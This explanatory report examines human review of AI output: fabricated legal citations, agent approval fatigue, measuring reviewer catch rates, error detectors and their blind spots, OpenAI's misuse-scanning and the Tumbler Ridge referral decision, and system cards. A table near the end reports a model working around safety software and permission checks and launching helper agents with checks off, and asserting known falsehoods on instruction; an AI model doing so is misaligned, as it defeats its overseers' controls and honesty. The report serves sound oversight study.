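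In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, lawyers missed several chances to catch an error. A lawyer used ChatGPT to find precedents for a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and the model invented some. He asked ChatGPT whether one was real, and it answered that it was. A colleague signed the filing without looking the cases up. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge ordered copies. The passenger's lawyers submitted texts that the model had also invented. The judge fined them and made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the false opinions.

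Three years later, courts are less patient, but penalties are often still modest. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who wrote that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse", fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The judge also granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that lawyers in such cases sometimes win because they were right on the merits.

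The time needed for checking explains little here, since a lawyer can check whether a case exists in a minute or two, far less time than the nurse needs for her 12 claims. The colleague who signed in *Mata* never looked for the error, so the case is evidence about missing review more than about the limits of reviewers. Courts have responded by explicitly requiring the check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule change requiring filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

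Checking that a case supports the point it's cited for is harder than checking that it exists, because a lawyer has to read the case rather than just run a quick search. Lawyers still need to do this when they use specialised research tools that draw on real legal databases. A 2025 article that the UNC Law Library cites put these tools' error rates at 17% to 33%, though newer tools may well do better.

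Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government shows the same failure in a firm with layers of managers to check its work. The report, on an automated system that penalises welfare recipients, cited academic works that don't exist. Both Deloitte and the government department that published the report had people whose job was to read it, but the person who caught the errors was an outside academic who knew the field well enough to find the titles odd. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a language model, and agreed to repay part of its fee.

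### Approving an agent's actions

A person reviewing a letter or a report at least has a finished text to check. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and searching the web, and it may ask the user to approve steps along the way. Suppose an agent asks for approval 30 times an hour and one request in 500 would do real damage. On average, the user will approve harmless requests for almost 17 hours before reaching one she should refuse.

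*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. It cites a post by Anthropic that introduced an automatic mode for its coding agent as "a safer way to skip permissions". Anthropic's decision to offer a way around its own approval prompts suggests that the prompts were not working very well.

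A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, though. A user who approves 97 of 100 requests may have stopped reading them, or may have an agent that makes few bad requests.

Interviews give a better idea of what people do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. They put much of their effort in earlier, by forbidding certain actions, agreeing a plan with the agent and cutting the task into small pieces, and then reviewed the finished code. For that review many of them relied on shortcuts:

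- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary of its changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". A nurse who approves a fluent letter about a disease she has never treated is in a very similar position.

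One developer took no shortcuts, reading and approving every line because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would use. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and some are defensible. Passing tests are good evidence if a person has examined the tests, but much weaker if the agent wrote both the tests and the code. Corrections also add work, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others, so the developer has to review everything again.

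Mitchell and colleagues worry more about the long run. They apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less ready she is to step in when it fails. They add a mechanism specific to AI. Developers train models partly on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour such output, which makes the next user less likely to look closely. This loop could arise without bad intent if a company counts approvals as successes. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential", and their paper is a position paper that draws on existing studies.

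### How many errors get through?

A clinic can't judge its reviewers by the share of errors they catch, or its model by the number of drafts they reject. It needs to know how many errors reach patients, and that depends on both the model and the reviewers. Suppose the clinic sends 1,000 messages a month. After an update the model makes fewer errors, and the reviewers, who now seldom see one, pay less attention:

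| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 30 (60% of 50) | 4 (40% of 10) |
| Errors that reach patients | 20 | 6 |
| Drafts read for each error caught | 33 | 250 |

Patients are safer even though reviewers now catch a smaller share of the errors. If the reviewers had caught nothing, only 10 errors would have reached patients, half as many as before. People who cite falling vigilance as proof that AI is getting more dangerous are ignoring the drop in the number of errors the AI makes.

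The clinic can easily lose this gain. If it responds to better drafts by using the model for 5,000 messages a month, 30 errors get through, more than at the start. A better model's remaining errors may also be harder to spot or more serious. At two minutes each, reading 250 drafts to catch one error takes more than eight hours, so a manager will be tempted to cut the review.

The clinic can't tell from its records why rejections have fallen from 30 to 4. The drop is consistent with the favorable explanation in the table, but equally consistent with a model that is still wrong 5% of the time and reviewers who now catch only 8% of its errors. In the second case, 46 errors a month reach patients.

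BCG suggests comparing the share of answers reviewers reject with the error rate found in testing before launch. If tests led a company to expect 20% of answers to be wrong and reviewers reject only 5%, they are catching at most a quarter of the errors, unless the system has improved since the tests. To rule that out, the company needs a new measurement of the reviewers' performance.

Planting errors provides one. Suppose the clinic slips 20 drafts with known errors into the month's work, with a safeguard that stops them from being sent, and the reviewers find eight. That suggests a catch rate of 40%. The four genuine errors they found then imply a total of about 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10, so about six escaped. This estimate is rough because so few errors were planted. Finding 8 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 19% to 64%, or between 6 and 21 genuine errors in total. Even so, the scenario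 of 46 escaped errors looks unlikely. However, the planted errors have to resemble real ones, and *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are.

### Does required review mainly shift blame?

Few organisations that promise human review make measurements like these. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them, so the policies help justify the use of faulty systems. A government agency can defend a tool it shouldn't have bought by pointing to the official who signs off each decision, then leave that official to take the blame when the tool fails. Green proposed that agencies instead have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it properly, and submit both the justification and the evidence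 to public review.

Much of what has happened since supports him. OpenAI's business terms make the customer solely responsible for evaluating output. In the court cases, the lawyer pays the fine, not the chatbot's maker. Mitchell and colleagues complain that companies tell users to double-check everything but give them almost no means to do it. BCG, which has no obvious reason to side with critics of automation, describes a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice treated credit decisions as effectively automated because the people who nominally made them routinely relied on a score.

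But blaming the reviewer is sometimes fair. The lawyers in *Mata* could have found the error in minutes and had a professional duty to look, and fining them gives other lawyers a reason to check. A nurse who has two hours to review forty drafts, when checking them properly takes four, is in a very different position. Green's objection is strongest when an organisation requires proper review but has made it impossible. Even if a clinic employs reviewers to shift blame, reviewers who catch 60% of errors still spare 30 patients a month from a wrong message.

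So the dispute is largely about whether organisations can raise the catch rate enough to justify the cost, and there is now some evidence that they can.

### What improves review

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial of doctors trained in using AI. Seventy-two doctors worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numeric rating and a coloured traffic light calculated from the verdicts of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from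 that of the traffic light, and a light that wrongly showed green might do harm. Still, the added information improved the judgement of trained doctors, and the earlier trial had found that training alone was not sufficient protection.

The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers seems contradictory at first. Vaccaro and her co-authors found no clear benefit from explanations in 2024, but in their 2026 update, explanations were associated with better human performance. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped radiologists correct the model's errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, however, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

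*Trusting the Tool* cites research that may reconcile these findings by showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task from scratch. A link from the proposed dose to the patient's latest kidney test lets the nurse check the dose in seconds, whereas a confident paragraph about why the dose is appropriate could persuade her without helping her check it. BCG recommends showing evidence against an answer as well as for it. For example, a permit system that reports an application as complete would also mention that one document looks unfinished.

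Another approach is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. The nurse would write down the dose she expects, then open the draft and compare. Earlier experiments found that this reduces over-reliance, and it leaves a record of her independent judgement. It also uses up some of the time the draft was supposed to save, so the clinic might reserve it for messages about medication. Prompting people to think harder is less dependable. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked AI-written plans and drafts with different prompts to encourage scrutiny. People given a prompt about the AI's assumptions missed errors least often, while those given a "what if" prompt missed them most often, even more than people given no prompt.

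Planted errors can improve review as well as measure it. BCG recommends telling reviewers when they have missed one, and says these occasional reminders are often sufficient to keep them careful. This claim rests on a consultancy's experience rather than a controlled study, but it makes sense because if 1% of drafts are wrong and the clinic plants errors in another 2%, the nurse meets three times as many errors and has more reason to look. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed test to trigger a break or a change of task. They also propose watching for reviews that get faster while approvals stay constant. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use it against staff. Reviewers who know the clinic times them can also leave a draft open without reading it.

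Some of the most promising changes concern who does what. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the studies don't prove that this division caused the improvement. In the clinic, the model could explain how a medicine works and a nurse could write the dose herself. Mitchell and colleagues would also keep the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from approval, remove volume targets and have reviewers regularly do the work without AI so they can still judge it. Users may not welcome all of this, given early evidence noted in the same paper that people dislike systems designed to reduce their over-reliance.

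Each of these measures takes time, and if errors are rare enough, the clinic would do better to spend that time on patients. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule for how much evidence the clinic should have before it stops reviewing a kind of message. The clinic first decides what error rate it could accept without review, then divides three by that rate. If it carefully audits that many messages of that kind and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. For a limit of 1%, it needs 300 audits. Messages about opening hours might pass quite soon. For messages about doses, the clinic might set the limit at one in 10,000, and would then need 30,000 audits without an error before a nurse could stop reading them.

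## Can software choose what people need to check?

Suppose the clinic now sends 10,000 AI-drafted messages a month. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 333 hours, about the full working time of two nurses, and two minutes is too short for a thorough check. AI companies have the same problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, according to a letter from its vice president of global policy to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026), and no workforce could read everything they write. Software can instead pick out the items most likely to be wrong or harmful and send only those to people.

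### How a review queue works

In the clinic, the arrangement could look like this:

1. An error detector scores every draft. The higher the score, the more likely the draft is to be wrong.
2. The clinic sets a threshold. A nurse gets every draft that scores above it, along with the patient's chart, and can change or reject the message. The other drafts go straight to patients.
3. Each week a pharmacist carefully checks a random sample of the messages that scored below the threshold.
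4. The nurse and the pharmacist record what they decided and why, next to the draft's score.
5. Each month the clinic compares scores with decisions and moves the threshold if necessary.

The rest of the system depends on the random sample, though a busy clinic will be tempted to skip it. The nurse's decisions show how many of the flagged drafts were really wrong, but not how many wrong drafts the detector missed. A detector that flagged ten bad drafts a month and missed 290 would look perfect in the nurse's records.

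The threshold for review should depend on how much harm an error does. Let p be the probability that a draft is wrong, H the average cost of an error that reaches a patient, and c the cost of a review. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors they are shown, reading a draft is worthwhile when p × 0.7 × H is greater than c. Suppose a review costs $3. For messages about appointments, where a mistake might cost $300 to put right, the nurse should read any draft with more than a 1.4% chance of being wrong. For messages about doses, where a mistake might cost perhaps $30,000, the threshold falls to 0.014%, so in practice the nurse should read every draft.

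Most detectors produce a score rather than a probability, so an entropy of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance of error. To estimate that chance, the clinic has to work out from its own records what share of drafts with that score were wrong.

Rules also limit how a queue can be used. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified person to review every medical recommendation tailored to a patient, whatever its detector score. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an automated review of a published text does not count as human review. For such items, the clinic can use the scores to decide which drafts the nurse reads first or most slowly, but not which ones she skips.

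### How error detectors work

Some detectors compare a draft with a source. They split the draft into claims, and a small language model trained for the purpose labels each claim as supported by the source, contradicted by it or neither. This works well for a summary, where everything should come from one document, but less well for the clinic if the chart is incomplete. For example, if a patient takes a herbal remedy that nobody wrote down, a draft can agree with the chart in every detail and still be dangerous.

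The entropy in Chaturvedi and colleagues' example is called semantic entropy, and it measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published an influential test of it in *Nature* in 2024. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their result as showing that semantic entropy detects confabulations, a subset of false answers. The word has a narrower meaning here than in NIST's profile, referring to answers that the model makes up arbitrarily and that therefore tend to change from one attempt to the next.

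Whole letters are harder to compare than short answers, because two letters nearly always differ somewhere. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a version that tests one claim at a time. The software collects 25 answers to the same prompt and sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. Suppose a draft tells a patient to take a tablet with food. If 15 of the 25 answers support this, five contradict it and five don't mention food, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. The maximum for three groups is 1.10, so the claim deserves a check. However, if all 25 answers contradicted the claim, the entropy would be zero, just as if they had all supported it, so the clinic would also need to look at whether the answers support or contradict the claim.

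Sampling takes a lot of computation. With 25 extra answers per draft, the clinic would generate 250,000 extra texts a month to check 10,000 drafts. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, which would reduce the 25 extra answers to about 15. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that semantic entropy can't distinguish a gap in the model's knowledge from other reasons for uncertainty, so when a draft gets a high score, the nurse still has to find out what is wrong.

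The third approach uses a second model as a judge, which reads the question and the draft and estimates whether the draft is right. A judge can catch problems that simpler comparisons miss, but according to *HalluScan* (2026) it also tends to make things up itself and adds a good deal of computation. Judges can still help people, as in the trial where doctors did better with a traffic light based on three other models' verdicts.

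### Errors that a model repeats

Sampling misses mistakes that a model makes every time. To measure how much this matters, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked four language models science and trivia questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, then tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and errors that varied.

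They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its own answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
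| A probe of the model's internal state | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe combined with a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The ranges cover the four models and both sets of questions. A probe is a small network trained to recognise errors from the numbers inside a model as it processes an answer. These probes were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

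Semantic entropy did worse than chance in most of these tests. When all the samples agree, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible score, even if they all give the same wrong answer. Right answers sometimes vary a little, so the detector ranks the repeated error as safer than many of them.

A second model helped because models tend to repeat different errors. A larger model from another company consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Both models date from 2024, so the clinic should measure the overlap again for whichever two it uses. The clinic may not be able to look inside a commercial model, but it could run a freely downloadable one as the checker. In one of Tan and colleagues' comparisons, a probe of the model that wrote the answers scored 0.825, a probe of the second model alone scored 0.874, and the two together scored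 0.879.

In the same experiments, larger models made far fewer varying errors, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. As a result, a detector can catch a smaller share of a better model's errors. If a model made 200 varying errors and 100 repeated ones, a detector that catches 90% of varying errors and 10% of repeated ones would catch 190 of the 300, or 63%. If an improved model made only 50 varying errors but still 100 repeated ones, the same detector would catch 55 of 150, or 37%. Patients would be better off, since 95 errors would get past the detector instead of 110, but a clinic that still believed its detector caught 63% of errors would be badly mistaken.

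More recent results are mixed. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored only 0.595 on a benchmark of true and false answers. A detector that combined 31 signals, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825 in its best run. The others included whether the model's written reasoning was consistent and whether its answer changed when the question was reworded.

### What the clinic gains

Suppose that 3% of the drafts for the same 10,000 messages, or 300, are wrong. This share is called the base rate. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 240 of the 300 wrong drafts. Its false positive rate is 10%, so it also flags 970 of the 9,700 sound ones. The nurses read the 1,210 flagged drafts, about one in five of which is wrong, and catch 70% of the errors in them.

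The table compares this with three alternatives. The lower threshold raises the sensitivity to 90% and the false positive rate to 30%.

| What the nurses read | Drafts read | Errors stopped | Errors that reach patients | Drafts read per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 1,210 | 25 | 275 | 48 |
| Flagged drafts | 1,210 | 168 | 132 | 7 |
| Flagged drafts, lower threshold | 3,180 | 189 | 111 | 17 |
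| Everything | 10,000 | 210 | 90 | 48 |

With the detector, the clinic gets 80% of the benefit of reading every draft with 12% of the work. Lowering the threshold is not worthwhile here, because the nurses would have to read 1,970 more drafts to stop 21 more errors.

Of the 132 errors that still reach patients, the detector missed 60, and the other 72 were in drafts that a nurse read and approved. If better working conditions raised the nurses' catch rate from 70% to 90%, the nurses would stop 48 more errors. Raising the detector's sensitivity by ten percentage points, with no extra false positives, would stop only 21 more. A clinic with money for one improvement should probably spend it on the nurses' working conditions.

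An 80% sensitivity at a 10% false positive rate is also a generous assumption. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. At the same false positive rate, a detector with *BEACON*'s best AUROC of 0.825 would flag only about half of the wrong drafts, and the nurses would stop roughly 108 errors instead of 168. With semantic entropy, at 0.595, they would stop about 36, compared with 21 by reading the same number of drafts at random, a gain that hardly justifies generating the samples it needs.

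If a better model gets only 0.5% of drafts wrong, the detector flags 40 bad drafts and 995 good ones. The nurses read almost as much as before, but only one flagged draft in 26 is wrong, so they may start to treat flags as false alarms.

### Scanning conversations for misuse

AI companies use similar queues to look for people who misuse their models. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how this works in ChatGPT. Automated systems scan what users write and do. They include classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories such as threats), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. When these systems flag a conversation or account, trained staff review it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time.

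The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. Users can appeal against a ban. Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Detecting people who are planning violence is much harder than checking doses because they are so rare. Suppose 100 out of 100 million conversations come from people planning violence. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1%, far better than the clinic's detector, would flag 90 of them along with about 100,000 others. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. Most of the rest would come from novelists, gamers, frightened people and angry people who will never hurt anyone.

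The nurse can compare a dose with the chart, but OpenAI's staff have to predict what a stranger will do from what that person typed. They can ban an account without that prediction, because a breach of the rules is enough and is there in the text, but they need it to decide whether to call the police.

### The account that OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The victims were her mother, her stepbrother, and five students and an educational assistant at a school, where she then killed herself, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

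The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. O'Leary's letter of 26 February confirms that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers examined it for breaches of the usage policy and for possible referral to the police. The letter says OpenAI closed the account but did not call the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

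About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, but accounts differ on who decided against it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the *Journal*'s story, the group did, while according to The Decoder's summary, management did. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that the system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it (Claims Journal, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims. If they are true, the reviewers lacked the authority that proper human review requires, but if the staff made the decision themselves, the problem was their threshold for alerting the police.

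Either way, the software had picked out the right account for people to check. OpenAI also has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the suspect's second account only after the suspect's name became public.

OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for calling the police. Staff can now refer a user even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems.

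It's not clear when the criteria changed. The letter refers to work with outside experts "several months ago", and Global News asked for a date but didn't get one. The date matters because if the new criteria were in force before February, OpenAI could have applied them to the accounts it had already flagged. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, said that the company would now do this and report any cases that qualified, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Any organisation that moves a threshold should review the decisions it made under the old one, which is a good reason to keep records of them.

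OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. In September, people who were at the shooting, including students, filed thirty complaints accusing executives of putting the company's image before public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The province sued later that month, alleging that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

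The call might have done so, but that depends on what the police would have found and been able to do in June 2025. Judging the threshold, rather than this one decision, also requires knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming and led to nothing. If there were five, OpenAI should clearly have reported them all, but if there were 5,000, doing so would have sent the police to thousands of people who were no danger. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national threshold, which would at least mean the decision was no longer left to a company with a reputation to protect.

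### Counts without error rates

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police or other authorities between July and September 2026, according to a post it published on 30 October. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the post gives no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. The post also leaves out how many conversations the referrals came from. Without those numbers, people outside the company can't tell whether 200 referrals is too many or too few.

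OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One is about a farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators had to judge his messages without that context. The case may well be a success for the system, but it also shows how much a false positive could harm someone.

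OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, covering "the effectiveness of our safeguards". Rijo found no commitment to particular measurements. OpenAI's current figures are counts. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Such a count can rise because there is more abuse, more people use the product, or a classifier has become more sensitive or less accurate.

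Sensitivity is hard for OpenAI to measure. Checking a random sample of unflagged messages, as a pharmacist can at the clinic, would mean letting staff read the private conversations of people who had done nothing to attract attention. Without having staff read any more private conversations, OpenAI could still publish the share of flags that reviewers dismiss and the share of bans it reverses on appeal, and test the classifiers on invented conversations.

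Such systems are very widely used; ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users. It is harder to know how many clinics or publishers use error detectors on their own output, because neither the EU's transparency rules nor the usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI require them to disclose this. The published error rates for these tools mostly come from researchers' test questions, not from messages to patients.

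### Drafts that the detector doesn't flag

In the clinic's example, 60 of the 8,790 unflagged drafts (0.7%) are wrong. That is well below the overall error rate of 3%, but staff can easily start to treat "not flagged" as "checked".

This is a problem even when nurses still read every draft. Without a detector, they catch 70% of the 300 errors, or 210. Now suppose the clinic shows them the flags and they relax when they see none, so they catch only 20% of the errors in unflagged drafts. If they still catch 70% of the errors in flagged drafts, they stop 168 there and 12 in the others. That total of 180 is 30 fewer than without the detector, so patients are less safe even though the detector works. To catch 210 again, the nurses would have to find 82.5% of the errors in flagged drafts. That is possible if a flag makes them look harder, but the clinic would have to measure whether it does.

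If a clinic could never have read most of its messages, the relevant comparison is between the queue and a random sample of the same size. Reviewing the queue stops 168 errors, while reviewing the sample would stop 25. The case for the detector is therefore strongest when it helps reviewers who already lacked time to read everything choose what to check. It is weakest when managers use the detector to justify cutting a review that worked.

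The 60 missed errors are also unlikely to be random. Many will probably be errors that the model repeats, because sampling misses those. For example, messages to dozens of patients may include the same confident but false statement that a common painkiller is safe for people with kidney disease, and the software will flag none of those messages.

Repetition makes such an error easier to find by audit. If all 60 messages repeated the same mistake, a pharmacist who checked 200 unflagged messages at random would have about a 75% chance of seeing at least one. The clinic could then search its outbox for the other 59. Measuring the detector's sensitivity takes far more work. An audit of 1,000 unflagged messages would turn up about seven errors, which would only narrow the sensitivity to between about 65% and 91%. That audit would also nearly double the number of messages people have to read.

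## What documentation should accompany a system, and does it?

If the clinic's pharmacist finds that the model keeps listing a common painkiller as safe for people with kidney disease, she needs a place to record the error where the nurses who review drafts can find it. The company behind the model may have already described the error deep in a report that nobody at the clinic has opened.

*Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a University of California, Berkeley guide for managers, sorts documentation by whether it describes data, a model, a finished system or an organisation's practices. The table adapts this scheme, with invented examples in the last column.

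| Document | What it records | Who writes it | What a reviewer might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where training data came from, when, whom it covers and what is missing | The people who assembled the data | The medical texts are mostly about adults, so children's doses need extra care |
| Model card | A model's intended uses, test results and known failures | The model's developer | Nobody tested the model on court rulings, so a newsroom should check those summaries line by line |
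| System card | The tests, limits and safeguards of a model or product | The provider | The model tends to guess when it should admit ignorance |
| Deployer's records | One system's purpose, instructions, versions, reviews and incidents | The clinic or newspaper | Four drafts last month got the painkiller wrong |

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, when most models did a single job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a high average can hide poor results for one group. If a tenth of the clinic's messages are in Polish, a model that gets 99% of the English drafts right and only 79% of the Polish ones averages 97%.

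The distinction between a model card and a system card has become less clear for today's general-purpose models. Smith and Luka point out that companies such as Anthropic both develop models and run products on them, so they often publish one document for both.

### What the clinic has to write down itself

A provider can describe its model, but it doesn't know how a clinic uses it, and the same model behaves differently in different products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that in tests on claude.ai, the company's own chat service, the standing instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests. A clinic that connects to the model directly and writes its own instructions can't count on the same improvement.

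The system also changes after launch. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that providers update models and safety layers after release, while deployers change their instructions and source documents, so the system that an inspector examines may not be the one running a week later. The clinic's records therefore need dates. They should cover:

- the system's purpose, and the kinds of message for which staff may not use it
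- the exact version of the model, and when it changed
- every version of the standing instructions that go to the model with each patient's question
- the score at which the error detector sends a draft to a nurse, and the reason for choosing it
- reviewers' decisions, with any harm or near miss

Suppose the nurses normally reject about four drafts a week for leaving out a warning, and in the second week of October they reject 15. The records show that on 5 October a manager added "keep replies under 100 words" to the instructions, and that the provider switched to a new version of the model on the 14th. The rejections rose on the 6th, so the word limit is the more likely cause. The clinic can remove it, run the same questions again and see whether the warnings return. It can also search for messages that went out between those dates. Without the records, the staff would probably blame the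 new model, because everyone had heard about it.

### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card on 1 September 2026. It covers one model in two versions, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for vetted users. The card runs to more than 200 pages, but a deployer could get several useful warnings from the summary and introduction alone:

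| What Anthropic reports | What a deployer could do about it |
|---|---|
| On factual questions with nothing to look up, the model declines to answer less often than its predecessor Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones | Supply the patient's chart or the source article, and don't take a confident answer as a sign of knowledge |
| It goes along more readily than recent Claude models with instructions to assert things it knows to be false, if it judges the harm low | Check the standing instructions for claims that are untrue or out of date |
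| The quality of its output varies by language | Give reviewers of Polish messages more time |
| Its knowledge stops in June 2026 | Check anything newer, such as a drug warning from July or a mayor elected in September |
| During internal use, it sometimes worked around safety software or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with those checks off | Restrict what an agent can reach, instead of trusting it to ask |

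Anthropic reports that the behaviour in the last row occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. That is reassuring for a clinic with 10,000 messages a month, which would expect less than one case, but a software company whose agents produce a million outputs a month could see up to 100.

The summary is much less helpful on how often the model gets facts wrong. It compares the model with earlier ones ("slightly below Mythos 5") without giving a rate. The section on factual errors starts on page 122, and the results of two healthcare tests take up at most two pages, from page 198. Anthropic devotes 27 pages to the model's welfare. Anthropic did most of the testing itself, and outside groups did some.

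The card describes the training data only broadly, as "publicly available information from the internet", public and private datasets, and text from other models. An editor can't tell from this whether the model learned from her newspaper's archive or from a website that copies it badly. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June release of Mythos 5, likewise lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

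For advice on oversight, the card directs readers to the separate Usage Policy, which requires qualified reviewers in medicine and law. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for people who build on the next version, gives more practical advice on approvals and on tasks that the model abandons too early. A clinic manager who read only the system card would miss both the reviewer requirement and the practical advice.

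### Error rates that don't transfer

OpenAI's card for a rival model shows why a published error rate needs careful reading. According to The Next Web (2026), the "hallucination rate" of GPT-6 Astra is 4.2%, down from 12.2% for the model before it. The article doesn't name the test, so the figure can't be taken to mean that one in 24 of the clinic's drafts would contain an invention. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only one subsection on hallucinations, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". If the figure comes from there, it describes conversations in which someone had already complained about an answer, and the rate for ordinary messages should be lower. But users don't flag errors they fail to notice, and the clinic most needs to know about those.

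OpenAI built its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. It also runs the tests without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. The scores are therefore useful for comparing one model with the next, but they are a poor guide to the error rates a particular deployer will see.

Published figures can also be wrong. OpenAI released the card on 3 September. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the test incorrectly. A clinic that chose the model in the first fortnight because of those scores would have relied on incorrect figures, though it could later find the correction in OpenAI's public change log.

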